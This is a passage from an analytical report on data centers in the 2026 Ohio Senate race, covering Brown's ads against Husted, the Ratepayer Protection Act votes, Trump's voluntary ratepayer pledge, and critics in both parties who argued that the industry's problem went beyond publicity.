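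Democrats pressed the issue more in most of the country, although total spending was split almost evenly, with over $22 million supporting Republicans and more than $21 million supporting Democrats. More than half of the Republican spending was in Georgia, which accounted for about 30% of all spending, or some $13.5 million. Outside Georgia, at most about $11 million supported Republicans and at least about $18 million supported Democrats. Democrats also ran 127 of the 194 ads.

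The $45 million spent on data center ads was small by the standards of American elections. The Ohio Senate race alone eventually drew more than ten times as much advertising on all subjects. Most of the data center money, about $32 million, went into races for governor, and another $8 million went into House races. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution pointed out to NPR that the federal government has little to do with permits for data centers, so voters who want to stop one have more reason to press a governor than a senator. Ohio's was a rare Senate race with heavy spending on the issue.

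## Brown's charges against Husted and Husted's answer

Sherrod Brown aired his first television ad about data centers in the week of 6 July 2026, about six weeks before the NRSC wrote to the AI companies. In it he called Jon Husted a chief ally of the industry and tied him to projects that people blame for higher energy prices, according to Cama's *Data centers heat up Ohio Senate race* (2026). By 20 July he had released two more, according to Parks's *Sherrod Brown aims to court anti-data center voters* (2026). These are probably the three ads the committee counted in its memo.

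### The ads

In two of the ads, Brown attacked Husted for supporting tax breaks for data center developers. In the third, he promised to make data centers pay the full cost of their electricity. Sivaraman's *Ohio U.S. Senate candidates offer contrasting visions for data centers*, in the Ohio Capital Journal, describes the ads and compares both candidates' records.

Brown took his most repeated phrase from the press. The narrator of one ad says Husted has "been called the face of data centers in Ohio" but doesn't say by whom. Downs traces the description to Cleveland.com, which used it in March 2026, four months before the ads. That made it harder for Husted to dismiss the phrase as the Brown campaign's invention.

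The narrator then asks who Husted is "really working for". WCPO reported that Brown's ads also called Husted "a chief reason Ohio has so many of those centers" and accused him of having "force-fed the massive energy-sucking facilities". In an August interview quoted by WYSU, Brown called him "the point man for these 230 or 240 new data centers" and said Husted had pushed the legislature into $2.5 billion of tax subsidies. That figure needs to be checked separately.

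Brown's slogans have a serious argument behind them. Husted was Ohio's lieutenant governor for six years and supported the state's generous tax breaks for data center companies. In 2025 the tax breaks cost Ohio more than 11 times what the state had expected, according to Signal Ohio reporting that Sivaraman cites. The state had the most leverage over the companies before they built, when it could still have attached conditions to the tax breaks, and Brown told WCPO that Husted could have put guardrails in place then. Husted introduced a bill on who pays for the data centers' power only after he had left state office and Brown's ads had started.

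### What Husted did as lieutenant governor

Husted took office as lieutenant governor in January 2019. A month later Google announced its first major data center in Ohio, and Husted said in a press release that the state was "becoming the tech capital of the Midwest". He went on leading ribbon cuttings and issuing similar releases for years, according to Talking Points Memo's *The Ohio Republican Begging the Senate to Help Him*. The outlet leans left, but Sivaraman quotes several of the same kind of statement, and Husted has not hidden them. The main projects in Sivaraman's account are these:

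| Year | Project | Reported state tax break | Husted's office |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Amazon, Hilliard | $81 million | Secretary of state |
| 2017 | Meta, New Albany | $37 million over 40 years | Secretary of state |
| 2019 | Google, New Albany ($600 million) | $43.5 million over 15 years | Lieutenant governor |
| 2023 | Amazon, across Ohio ($7.8 billion) | No figure | Lieutenant governor |
| 2024 | Google, central Ohio (another $2.3 billion) | No figure | Lieutenant governor |

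Amazon and Meta had therefore come to Ohio before Husted had any part in recruiting companies for the state. Google's first project came so early in his term that most of the negotiations probably took place under the previous governor, John Kasich. The two later announcements are better evidence for Brown because they were much larger and because Husted, in the 2023 release, named artificial intelligence as a use for Amazon's computing power. By then he knew what kind of growth he was promoting.

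Husted did not create the sales tax exemption either. The legislature passed it in 2011, when he was secretary of state, and slightly relaxed its investment requirements in the 2017 budget, Signal Ohio reported. The exemption was eight years old when he became lieutenant governor. In that role he could press lawmakers to keep it, and WYSU says he "fiercely backed" it, but he had no vote on it.

Husted also did not run JobsOhio, the private nonprofit corporation that leads Ohio's effort to attract employers. Cooper (2026) told state lawmakers in *JobsOhio Testimony* that the corporation "does not exercise governmental authority". Sivaraman calls Husted's role in several billion-dollar projects "pivotal", but the article gives evidence only of public promotion and support for tax breaks. It does not include a project that Husted approved on his own authority.

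It is therefore fair to call Husted "the face of data centers," and WCPO found it accurate that he helped bring many of them to Ohio. Calling him "a chief reason" is harder to defend, since the exemption and some of the largest companies were there before him. Brown's count was plainly wrong, because he blamed Husted for all of Ohio's roughly 240 data centers, including those that opened before 2019.

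"Force-fed" also goes too far if it means that Husted made towns accept data centers. Many Ohioans felt they had no say, partly because developers commonly use nondisclosure agreements to keep their plans secret. A June 2026 bill would have let public records requests override those agreements, but it failed. The secrecy came mainly from the companies and the officials who signed the agreements, though Husted, who championed the projects as lieutenant governor, could have objected to it.

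The ad's narrator asks whom Husted was working for and leaves viewers to answer. Sivaraman reports that the oil company Chevron gave $200,000 in June to a super PAC supporting Husted, and that a super PAC favoring nuclear energy spent almost $75,000 on ads for him in the second quarter. Gas and nuclear companies stand to gain from data centers' demand for power, and Husted has said since 2023 that he wants those fuels to supply it. This shows at most that he and the companies share an interest. His views are common among Ohio Republicans, and he could have held them without the money.

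### Husted's defense

Husted first argued that data centers are good for Ohio, saying they create construction jobs and broaden the tax base of rural communities. On 22 July, while Brown's ads were on the air, he made a different argument on a conservative podcast. "If you're connected to a wire, you're using the data center," he said, and "when we look in the mirror, we are the problem."

Husted's answer helped his opponents. About a dozen Democrats in the Lima area held an event in August to accuse him of blaming Ohioans for their own electric rates, according to WLIO's *Lima-area Democrats call for change as Ohio data center debate continues*. Nearly everyone uses data centers, as Husted said, but an Ohio data center may serve customers anywhere, so Ohioans' use does not explain why the state has so many of them or why it should subsidize them.

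In a late July interview reported by WYSU, he changed his position on the exemption and said that Ohio should stop awarding it. "They've earned that backlash," he said of the companies. In his view, they had done "a terrible job" of explaining the value of data centers, and the NRSC told them much the same three weeks later. But he also criticized them for not offering to pay nearby communities' energy bills, a complaint about their conduct that better publicity would not answer.

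Like Brown, Husted wanted local residents to decide where data centers go, and he saw very little role for Washington. Brown had called approval "a local decision with everyone knowing what is at stake" at a stop in Ironton on 11 July.

Under local control, a town can reject a data center because of noise or the loss of farmland, but it has no vote on one in the next county, even if its residents end up helping to pay for the new power lines that data center needs. Utility regulators decide how to divide those costs.

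The Times Leader's *Data centers front and center in Ohio Senate race* (2026) reported that neither candidate had called for a moratorium by late September. It still listed whether Ohio should keep paying to attract companies as a point of dispute. If Husted meant what he said in July, the candidates agreed on that question as well as on power costs, and their remaining dispute was mostly about who was responsible for the past.

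Opponents of data centers saw many similarities between Brown and Husted. Austin Baurichter, a volunteer lawyer for Conserve Ohio, which is collecting signatures to put a moratorium on the 2027 ballot, compared the two men's promises to handing an umbrella to someone drowning in a flood. He estimated that about 65% of the group's members were conservative or had voted for Trump, and said Brown might be the "lesser of two evils" for them.

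### Brown's own record

Husted's campaign had a good reply, which was that Brown had once welcomed data centers too. In 2010, as a first-term senator, Brown secured $2.8 million for a research center near Dayton to develop water cooling for large data centers. In 2015 he issued a press release celebrating Amazon Web Services' arrival in New Albany. Husted's campaign and the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, both publicized the 2015 release.

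Sivaraman found that the 2015 release was Brown's only public statement on data centers in his years in Congress, while Husted promoted them repeatedly and supported the tax breaks. The industry was much smaller in 2015. US electricity consumption grew by only 0.1% a year from 2005 to 2020, then by 1.7% a year through 2026. A senator in 2015 had little reason to think a data center would affect anybody's electric bill. Husted could say the same about Google's project in 2019, but less easily about the deals he praised in 2023 and 2024.

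Brown responded by repeatedly raising Husted's years in state office, the tax breaks and electric rates. He did not explain in detail why he had changed his mind, and he was cautious about what he would do next. The state's construction trades council had endorsed him in March, and the head of the Columbus-area council estimated in May that data centers made up at least 40% of its members' work hours. When Amy Acton, the Democratic nominee for governor, announced her support for a conditional moratorium, Brown did not respond to Sivaraman's question about it.

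Husted's spokeswoman, Amy Natoce, made a broader charge, telling Downs that Brown "had three decades in Congress to lead on this issue" and "did nothing". Brown left no significant legislation on data centers, but they were hardly an issue for most of that time. Husted also thought the federal government had little business regulating them. By that reasoning, state officials in Columbus, who then included Husted, were best placed to act.

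### What Husted's bill would have required

The bill was Husted's best evidence that he was on the side of ratepayers. His opponents saw it as a reaction to Brown's ads. The dates give each side something:

- In February 2026, on a visit to the Ohio Statehouse, Husted said that data centers should produce their own electricity so that the cost "doesn't hit ratepayers".
- On 4 March he joined President Trump at the White House for a meeting about technology companies funding their own power, described in Sen. Jon Husted's office's *Husted attends roundtable with president on lowering energy costs* (2026).
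- On 18 June Representatives Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026).
- In the week of 6 July Brown's first ad went on the air.
- On 16 July Husted introduced the Senate version.
- On 20 July he announced it in Sen. Jon Husted's office's *Husted leads bill to protect Americans from footing the bill* (2026).

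Sivaraman dates the bill to one day after "Brown's ad", which must mean one of the later ads. Husted held the position well before Brown attacked him, but the House bill had been available for four weeks when he took it up, within days of the first ad. Brown probably influenced when Husted acted but not his position.

The U.S. Senate's *Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026) would have added a standard to a 1978 federal law that lists policies for state utility regulators to consider. Under the standard, an electric utility would charge a very large data center the "full, incremental cost" of any power plant, transmission line or local upgrade needed to serve it. For example, if a utility had to build a $300 million line only because of one data center, that data center, rather than other customers, would pay the full $300 million.

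The company would have to provide a contribution or a financial guarantee before the utility built anything, and it would still owe the cost if it later canceled its contract or stopped buying power. This protection is sensible because without it, if a data center closes early, the utility may recover the money it spent on construction from its other customers.

The bill would not have required any state to adopt the standard. Regulators would have had one year to begin considering it and two years to reach a decision. The standard would have covered only data centers that requested or signed a power agreement after the bill became law, and existing agreements would not have changed. The centers would also have needed a peak demand of at least 100 megawatts at one site. That would have excluded some hyperscale centers, since Sivaraman puts the lower limit for that category at 40 to 50 megawatts.

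The bill would probably have changed less in Ohio than in many states, because it exempted any utility for which the state had already adopted a comparable standard or held a proceeding to consider one. In 2025, Ohio's utility commission had let AEP Ohio, which serves the Columbus area, treat data centers differently from other customers. Rep. Bob Latta's office listed Ohio among the states that already had special rates for such customers in a statement supporting the House bill. Since the exemption applied to each utility separately, regulators might still have had to consider the standard for others in the state.

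Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners thought the bill would "largely reinforce" a change already under way in the states, according to Howland's *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (2026). Joshua Basseches, a professor of energy policy at Case Western Reserve University, told Sivaraman that Congress had never legislated in this area. He expected lawsuits and fights over authority if the bill became law, but found the agreement between the parties encouraging.

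Husted's office accurately announced the bill as requiring states to "consider" standards. Natoce, speaking for his campaign, overstated it, telling Downs that it would require companies to cover the cost of their own electricity and send any surplus back to the grid. The bill has no provision about surplus electricity and leaves the question of payment to the states. ABC News also overstated the bill, reporting that states would have to set up new standards.

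### How the campaigns used the memo

After the memo leaked in August, Brown could say that Republicans' own campaign committee agreed with him about Husted's biggest weakness. His campaign manager, Patrick Eisenhauer, repeated the charge that Husted had brought in "hundreds of data centers" and added that Husted had "blamed families for skyrocketing utility rates", apparently a reference to the podcast. Eisenhauer also said that corporate friends were coming to "bail out" Husted, which revived the ad's question about whom the senator worked for.

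Husted had less to gain from discussing the issue. Natoce answered by pointing to the bill and Brown's years in Congress. An attack ad that Husted released around then did not mention data centers. It called Brown "Senator" and said he had been in Washington for 32 years, which Signal Ohio thought could lead some viewers to believe Brown was the incumbent.

At an energy summit in Columbus after the leak, Husted spoke for five minutes, mentioned data centers once and left without taking reporters' questions, according to News From The States. Ohio's other senator, Bernie Moreno, said much more about data centers. Husted's silence was understandable, since any comment would remind voters of the issue, but it left Brown's account largely unanswered outside Washington.

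### The Senate votes in September

The House Committee on Energy and Commerce (2026) approved the House bill 52 to 0 on 21 July, and the full House passed it 417 to 3 on 16 September. The next day, Husted tried to pass it in the Senate by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block.

Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, blocked the Republican proposal for making data centers pay. He wanted to pass his own bill instead, which would make data centers and other very large customers pay for the grid upgrades they need. Within minutes Moreno blocked that bill too, as Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026) reported.

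Husted's speech that day was close to the message the NRSC had tested in its polls. He said that if Americans came to believe that every new data center raised their bills, "communities will reject plans, construction will slow and China will gain ground". He asked Congress to prevent this by changing who pays, whereas the committee had asked the companies in its memo to improve their image.

On 30 September the Republican leader, John Thune, held a vote on whether to take up the House bill. It needed 60 votes and got 57, with 43 against. Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026) names four Democrats who voted in favor: Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, and Jon Ossoff and Raphael Warnock of Georgia. Republicans held 53 seats, so every Republican must have voted yes and everyone else on the Democratic side no.

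Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, who wanted the payments to be mandatory, said, "The bill is a fraud, plain and simple." Husted told reporters that passing it was the only way to show voters before the election "whose side you're on". The Associated Press' *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate as Lawmakers Take Final Votes* (2026) reports both quotations and adds that Democrats knew passage could help Husted win.

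Schumer was right that the bill was weak, but he exaggerated in calling it a fraud. Nearly every House Democrat had voted for it, and passing it would not have stopped the Senate from adopting something stronger later. Husted also exaggerated when he told the Senate that the bill was the only available path that "will lower electricity prices". At best, it would eventually have spared some ratepayers an increase. Even if Trump had signed it the next day, states would have had until the fall of 2027 to begin considering the standard and until the fall of 2028 to decide.

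Congress then left Washington for all of October, so Husted returned to Ohio without a law to show voters. He could still blame Democrats for blocking his bill, but that argument is hard to make in a 30-second ad, especially to people who have heard for three months that he is the face of data centers. The bill will expire if it has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

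## The case for data centers made by Trump and the AI companies

At a White House cryptocurrency event on 19 August, President Trump conceded that data centers could use "a little public relations help", but said that if he were a mayor or governor, he would "absolutely want" one for the jobs and the taxes. Fox Business' *Trump says any governor or mayor should want to welcome an AI* (2026) also quotes his warning that places that refused would be "left behind because there are plenty of places that want it".

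Trump had said much the same about public relations in the spring, as Fortune reported in *Trump admits the hyperscalers 'need some PR help'*. His reason was that people thought a data center would raise electricity prices, and he said "it's not going to happen". On this view, the public had a fact wrong and somebody needed to correct it, which is a smaller problem than the "toxic brand" the NRSC described.

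Two days after the White House meeting, reporters asked Trump whether he wanted Republican candidates to share his position. "If a Republican's against the data center, that's OK with me," he answered, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says it's 'OK with me' if Republicans disagree with him* (2026). He still praised the "tremendous income" that data centers bring, but acknowledged that "not every location is perfect for it".

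He was less tolerant of communities and states that refused data centers. Earlier in August he had called it a mistake for Texas to say no to an industry that "could be bigger than oil", Goldenstein (2026) reported. By 31 August he had also dropped the point about location. In a post quoted in The Pulse of NH's *'Let Data Reign'* (2026), he wrote that communities should refuse data centers only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor".

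### Taxes and jobs

PBS's *Trump expands pledge aimed at shielding consumers from energy cost hikes* reports that the companies say their taxes help fund school districts and lower homeowners' property taxes. A data center is a valuable property that needs few local services and adds no children to the schools, so most of the local tax it pays can go toward other people's costs. Unlike the argument about China, this one offers a benefit to the people who live near the data center.

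Supporters' favorite example is Loudoun County, Virginia. Data centers there generate $890 million a year in local tax revenue, according to *Manufactured Outrage* (2026), a report by Power the Future, a nonprofit that campaigns for fossil fuels. The group calculates that this revenue keeps property tax rates 25% below those of neighboring counties and saves the average homeowner $3,000 a year. Even if the figures are right, Loudoun is a poor guide for most towns because it is in northern Virginia, the largest data center market in the world. A town with one site can expect much less, especially if it attracted the site with a generous tax break.

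On jobs, Trump mostly talked about construction, which employs many people but only temporarily. Mark Weaver, a Republican strategist in Ohio, made a more careful case, telling the Washington Examiner that data centers could work in "distressed areas" if the companies paid their own way and benefited the community. The old enrichment plant in Pike County comes closer to that description than a site beside a playground in Hilliard.

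### The race with China

Supporters' national argument is that AI will bring economic and military power to whichever country leads in it, and that leading takes enormous computing capacity. They say China will keep building that capacity whatever Americans decide, so the United States will fall behind if enough American communities refuse data centers. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, called the American lead "vital" to the economy, diplomacy and military power in a June letter to the Justice Department (Cotton (2026)). Gizmodo's *Republicans Claim Anti-Data Center Movement Is a Chinese Psy-Op* (2026) reports that officials in Washington worried China could use highly advanced AI for military purposes if it developed it first.

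The argument about China is reasonable for the country as a whole but much weaker for any one town. Power the Future claims that every project blocked in America is one "Beijing builds unimpeded". But if plenty of places want data centers, as Trump said, a company that loses one site can usually find another, and China benefits at most from a delay. The argument does apply to a national moratorium, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed. While campaigning in Michigan, Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, accepted that "community concerns" mattered but called a broad moratorium "kind of a dangerous prospect right now", The Philadelphia Inquirer reported.

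Some conservatives doubted that the race with China was close enough to justify the hurry. In *Data Center Gaslighting*, published in the magazine The New American, Dragu (2026) counted more than 4,000 data centers in the United States and fewer than 450 in China, and asked why Americans should have to give up their standard of living for more. Kevin O'Leary, an investor planning a huge data center in Utah, had already argued on Tucker Carlson's show that the centers' power mattered, not their number, and that China was building bigger ones. Dragu replied that the United States was far ahead on that measure too.

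Trump agreed that the United States was ahead "by a lot". That makes a one-year pause look less dangerous than it would in a close race, though it does not justify a permanent ban, because a country can lose its lead if it stops advancing.

Campaign professionals disagreed about whether voters would care about the China argument. Weaver advised Republicans to talk about China "passionately", along with "common sense guardrails" for neighbors, taxpayers and the environment. Jim Manley, a Democratic strategist, sarcastically urged them to do so because he expected it to lose them votes.

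### The ratepayer protection pledge

Trump's answer on electricity prices was that the companies had already agreed to pay. He announced the ratepayer protection pledge in his State of the Union address on 24 February 2026, and on 4 March seven companies signed it: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) has five clauses:

| The companies promise to | What this should prevent | Limits in the wording |
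|---|---|---|
| Build, bring or buy new power supply and pay its full cost | Data centers using up existing supply and driving up everyone's price | They add extra capacity for the public only "where possible" |
| Pay for all new power lines and grid upgrades their centers require | Households paying for equipment that serves a data center | The text does not say who decides which upgrades a center requires |
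| Pay for the power and equipment whether they use it or not | Customers inheriting the cost of a plant or line that a company abandons | They "voluntarily negotiate" the rates with utilities and states |
| Hire locally and train workers | Communities gaining nothing after construction | No number of jobs and no sum of money |
| Coordinate with grid operators and share backup generators in a shortage | Blackouts | "Whenever possible" |

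The first clause works only if the power is new. If a company buys the output of an existing plant, the plant's former customers have to find electricity elsewhere, and their price rises. So the text requires "new or otherwise additive power plants".

The third clause covers the same risk as the financial guarantees in Husted's bill. Utilities have to build years ahead of demand, and much of the expected demand may never arrive. In *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement*, an analysis for Brookings, Klaus and MacCarthy (2026) cite an estimate that up to half of the large data centers announced for 2026 might not materialize, and a projection that residential rates would rise 15% to 40% by 2030 without new rate structures. They conclude that the pledge could deal with both problems if it were turned into rules. Brookings discloses that Amazon, Google,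 Meta and Microsoft are among its donors, though Klaus and MacCarthy are critical of the companies.

New power plants also take years to build, so a data center may open before its power plant does. But in an interview with his former lawyer Michael Cohen that aired on 23 August, Trump said data centers were not taking power from the grid because "they're making their own power plants". Axios' *Trump says communities that oppose data centers are "making a mistake"* (2026) corrected him, saying that some are building their own plants but others will draw on the grid. Latitude Media's *Energy industry greets White House data center deal with a shrug* reported that it was also unclear whether the pledge covered existing data centers or those under construction.

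The pledge has no enforcement mechanism. Trump declared in the proclamation accompanying the signing that the companies "guarantee" that their energy needs will not raise household electricity costs. *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), the text in the Federal Register, specifies no penalty for breaking the guarantee, no agency to check it and no deadline. Inside Climate News pointed out that companies can also withdraw at any time. Nick Zenkin, an analyst at Latitude Media's research arm, noted that federal energy regulators have no authority to enforce the promises. He said the signing was "basically a big press event" unless somebody wrote the promises into contracts or utility rates.

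On 23 July Trump added nearly 200 utilities, cooperatives, developers and states to the ratepayer protection effort. SAFE, an energy security group, welcomed this because ratepayer protection "only works" if those who shape the rates are committed to it. The White House's *Data centers pay their way. Ratepayers pay theirs* counts more than 300 organizations, which together cover about 80% of the power delivered to American homes and businesses. The list includes AEP Ohio and FirstEnergy, two utilities serving Ohio, and SB Energy, the developer of the Pike County campus.

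Adding signatures did not make the voluntary pledge binding, though the White House presented the longer list as its answer to skeptics who doubted that anyone could enforce it. The 23 governors who signed, all Republicans and including DeWine, promised even less than the companies. In the addendum to the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), they agree to carry out its principles "to the greatest extent possible in our respective positions". When Duke Energy joined, North Carolina's governor and attorney general asked it to turn the promise into enforceable protections, according to McLaughlin's *NC leaders push Duke Energy to make federal data center pledge legally binding* (2026).

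Free-market critics were equally harsh. In the Cato Institute's *Data-Center Ratepayer Measures Lack Enforcement, Cato Energy Expert Says* (2026), energy analyst Travis Fisher accused politicians of a "thoughts and prayers" approach, referring to both the pledge and the House bill that Husted later tried to get through the Senate. Fisher shared the politicians' goal but wanted more competition in electricity markets.

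State regulators can make the pledge's voluntary terms mandatory, and a few had begun to. In Virginia, users of 25 megawatts or more must sign contracts of at least 14 years and pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution they contract for, and 60% of the generation, even if they use none of it. Klaus and MacCarthy report that Ohio's regulators require large new customers to pay costs up front and reimburse the utility for everything it builds for them. Supporters could fairly say that Ohio was already dealing with part of the price problem. But the credit belongs mostly to the state's utility commission, and its rules do not resolve data centers' effect on the wholesale price of power, which Ohio shares with a dozen other states.

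### "They don't know how to fight"

Few people believed the companies' promises of taxes, jobs and protection from higher bills, and some supporters blamed the industry for making its case badly. Chamath Palihapitiya, a venture capitalist, responded to the memo by calling the situation a "powder keg" and writing that the AI industry had "failed miserably in doing the basics" of selling itself. Ryan Girdusky, a Republican strategist and podcaster, told the New York Times that the companies "didn't do a good enough job explaining anything".

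An unnamed Republican operative told Axios that the companies' communications teams "don't know how to fight" because they were "just used to fluffy ads and corporate media". He thought the pledge had already given them a winning message, that "not a single shovel should go into the ground" if a data center takes resources from the community. Industry officials told Axios that they expected to win the argument locally, with community funds, training programs and promises to cover the power and water they consume.

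The three critics' complaint about poor communication is plausible, since they want the industry to succeed and had no need to embarrass it. But they gave no evidence that a better explanation would have changed many minds, and two of them work in a business that sells messaging. Adopting the operative's message would also require action, since a company would have to cancel any project that failed the test.

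The companies signed the pledge in early March with the president beside them, but opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points in the Annenberg surveys over the next few months. Most people may never have heard of the pledge, which would support the complaint about communications. Or they may have heard of it and not believed it, or cared more about water, noise and land. Klaus and MacCarthy lean toward the last explanation and think settling the question of rates is unlikely to turn opponents into supporters.

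### Who organized the opposition?

Other supporters thought the industry faced an organized campaign. In *Manufactured Outrage*, published in April, Power the Future argued that national environmental groups had created "the false appearance of grassroots resistance" to help Democrats and obstruct Trump.

Its best evidence clearly shows that national groups helped local ones, as they do in most American political fights. Food & Water Watch, the sister group of Food & Water Action, called for a national moratorium in October 2025 and got more than 230 organizations to back a letter to Congress that December. One of its organizers said a moratorium bill in New York was "our idea". The Sierra Club's Georgia chapter supplied a toolkit with talking points and sample emails, and its Wisconsin chapter helped write a 34-page guide. An Indiana consumer group openly credited a national coalition with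 helping it organize against proposed sites.

The evidence that they created the opposition is much weaker. Power the Future traces money to the Sierra Club and its foundation from the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss and from funds with undisclosed donors. The largest grant it lists to either is $3.84 million, but it does not connect any of the grants to data centers, and the Sierra Club campaigns on many subjects. The report also presents phrases from Virginia, Wisconsin and Georgia as proof of a "common script". On electric bills, the phrases are "ratepayers pick up the tab", "costs shifted onto families and businesses" and "taxpayer subsidies hidden in credits". They express related complaints in different words, as one would expect from people with similar concerns.

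The dates also weaken the report's argument. Its timeline has the "coordinated escalation" beginning in October, but by its own figures, $98 billion of data center projects had already run into trouble in the second quarter of 2025, more than in the previous two years combined. Power the Future also concedes that the residents at town halls "are real" and that their concerns about water and power bills "are legitimate".

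On 4 June three House Republicans, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, John Joyce of Pennsylvania and Bob Latta of Ohio, asked the FBI director and White House technology advisers to brief them on foreign efforts to turn Americans against data centers. They relied on Power the Future and on the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank that promotes bitcoin. Power the Future had itself asked Congress for an investigation, according to Fox News. The Bitcoin Policy Institute had found articles in Chinese state media criticizing American data centers. It presented no evidence that the Chinese government coordinated with local campaigns, as Techstrong.it's *House Republicans seek FBI probe into efforts to slow data center expansion* (2026) noted.

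OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) provided better evidence of Chinese interference. The company had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, whose operators posed as Americans and posted cartoons and comments on X about data centers raising household bills. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the subject, but its description of the operation is specific and believable. The operators attached their posts to genuine news stories about electricity prices, so they were exploiting an existing complaint. They appear to have had little effect, according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026).

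Trump did not take up the theory that China was funding the movement. When a reporter asked him about it on the day of the letter, he said, "No, I'm not worried about it" (Portuondo, 2026, *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition*). His interior secretary, Doug Burgum, had said in May that the opposition was "not organic and local". Food & Water Watch dismissed the letter as "disingenuous attacks" and pointed to energy bills, water and pollution.

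Conservative opponents were especially annoyed, since the theory implied that the left had duped them. Dragu thought it likely that left-wing billionaires were exploiting the issue and that China wanted to slow American AI. He also has a conspiracy theory about data centers as a "digital prison". But he insisted that locals would complain even without these outsiders, and mentioned a man in Virginia who had moved his bed to the basement to escape the noise.

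Local organizers openly worked with people they disagreed with. Steve Swope, who organized against a project in a heavily Republican county in Georgia, said he avoided talking about carbon emissions because it would "alienate people that we really want to bring to our side". Power the Future treats this as concealment. It is also ordinary coalition building, and it worked only because his conservative neighbors had their own reasons to object.

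O'Leary had blamed the Chinese Communist Party for the opposition to his data center in Utah. In June, after demands from local activists and the state's Republican governor, he agreed to shrink the project by 75%.

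## Critics who said the problem was not publicity

Unlike most people who blamed poor salesmanship or outside agitators, many critics of the memo, from both parties, did not assume that data centers were a good deal for the places that got them.

### Hochul's objection

Governor Kathy Hochul of New York, a Democrat who had imposed a moratorium on new hyperscale data centers in July, told Axios that the NRSC's push was "tone deaf" and "wildly inappropriate". She did not think it was "government's role, certainly not the United States Senate's role," to tell companies how to market their products.

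She had the wrong organization in mind, because the NRSC is a party committee with no public powers. It cannot fine a company or hold up a permit if the company ignores it. Parties, unions and pressure groups often tell companies what to do, and the companies are free to refuse.

Part of her objection still holds, because senators lead the committee and vote on laws that affect these companies. Bernie Moreno, one of its vice chairs, blocked Heinrich's bill on grid costs a month later. A company has reason to take a request from senators more seriously than the same advice from an advertising agency. The published passages contain no threat or offer of favors, only a forecast that politicians would stay away from data centers. But some of those politicians run the committee that made the forecast. This matters more if the NRSC also wanted the companies' money, as some readers suspected.

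Hochul did see a role for government in what the companies build and what they pay. E&E News' *Hochul goes after tax incentives for data centers* reported that she planned to end state and local tax breaks for large data centers the following year, including those that local development agencies had negotiated. Her reason was that these were "very successful, very profitable companies". Her position is consistent, but she also had a political interest in it. In an interview for Axios' *Hochul's business-friendly data center plan* (2026), she recommended her approach to other Democrats and said, "I want Democrats to win."

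### Image, or who pays?

The NRSC wanted the companies to explain "who pays", but progressives in Ohio had been saying for months that the problem was who was paying. In March the progressive group Innovation Ohio (2026) publicized a project that had received $4.5 million in state tax incentives and would create only ten permanent jobs, or $450,000 per job. The group wanted companies to supply their own power and pay their fair share. Sherrod Brown made the same argument to WCPO after the leak.

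The progressives' objection depends on whether Ohioans were in fact subsidizing data centers. An advertisement might reassure a family that wrongly believes it is subsidizing one, but if the family is right, an honest advertisement would only confirm it.

On taxes they clearly were, because of the sales tax exemption, at least before counting whatever the new investment brought in. Electric bills are harder to judge, and Innovation Ohio carelessly exaggerated the increase. Its *Toolkit*, a set of talking points, says electricity costs rose "tenfold in one year". No household's bill rose that much. The figure probably refers to the capacity price, which a grid operator pays power plants to be available at peak demand and which makes up only part of a bill. The *Toolkit* also understated the group's stronger point, putting the state's tax breaks for data centers at $140 million a year, far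 below what they turned out to cost.

A week after the memo, Brookings described the backlash as "not just a communications problem" but a sign of worries about deeper faults in the economy, including inequality, the low taxes technology firms pay and billionaires' closeness to politicians. If that is right, charging data centers for their own power lines would not end the backlash either.

Vice President Vance came close to the progressives' diagnosis. *Can Trump Save Public Perception of Data Centers?* (Mitchell, 2026), a Daily Signal article, reports that on 31 August he said "probably 99%" of the backlash came from areas where a data center meant higher utility bills, and that he did not think the centers were "that controversial" otherwise. The 99% is surely wrong, since opponents talked to pollsters more about natural resources than about bills, so "who pays" is too narrow an account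 of the dispute. But the progressives' main complaint against the memo stands, because a drained aquifer or a lost farm isn't an image problem either.

### The same complaint from the right

Daniel Horowitz, a conservative columnist at Blaze Media (2026), had criticized his own party in June, two months before the memo. He wrote that the establishments of both parties had "largely sided with Big Tech" against communities that did not want to give up their land, power and water. He was especially scornful of Republican incumbents who talked about beating China and then made an "empty and impossible promise" to protect people from higher electric rates.

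Horowitz blamed campaign money. His best evidence was a remark to Politico by Brendan Steinhauser, a Texas Republican consultant who should know, having worked for Senator John Cornyn. Steinhauser said candidates were "between a rock and a hard place", since it was bad politics to look close to Big Tech but much of the money came from there. Horowitz took the theory too far when he argued that corporate money puts more pressure on politicians as they rise to higher office. One of his examples was Hochul, who had not signed a moratorium bill from New York's legislature, but she imposed a moratorium the next month.

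His argument was stronger in Ohio. Republicans there had promised to repeal the tax breaks, but the relevant committee adjourned until November without acting. The proposal before it would only have reduced tax breaks in the future, and the industry lobbied against even that. Companies advertising to win over Ohioans would have had to explain why they were fighting to keep the subsidy.

Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, agreed with the NRSC on a central point, that the companies and not the politicians had to make the case for data centers, and he thought they had done it terribly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said much the same two days earlier. But Bannon also objected to how the companies had behaved. He told Mitchell that the "Big Tech oligarchs" had tried to "muscle local communities" and had been at their ugliest in the rural and exurban areas where Trump is strongest.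 Better explanations do not usually win over people who feel bullied. Bannon was also "adamantly opposed" to the centers unless the companies could show what they would be used for over time.

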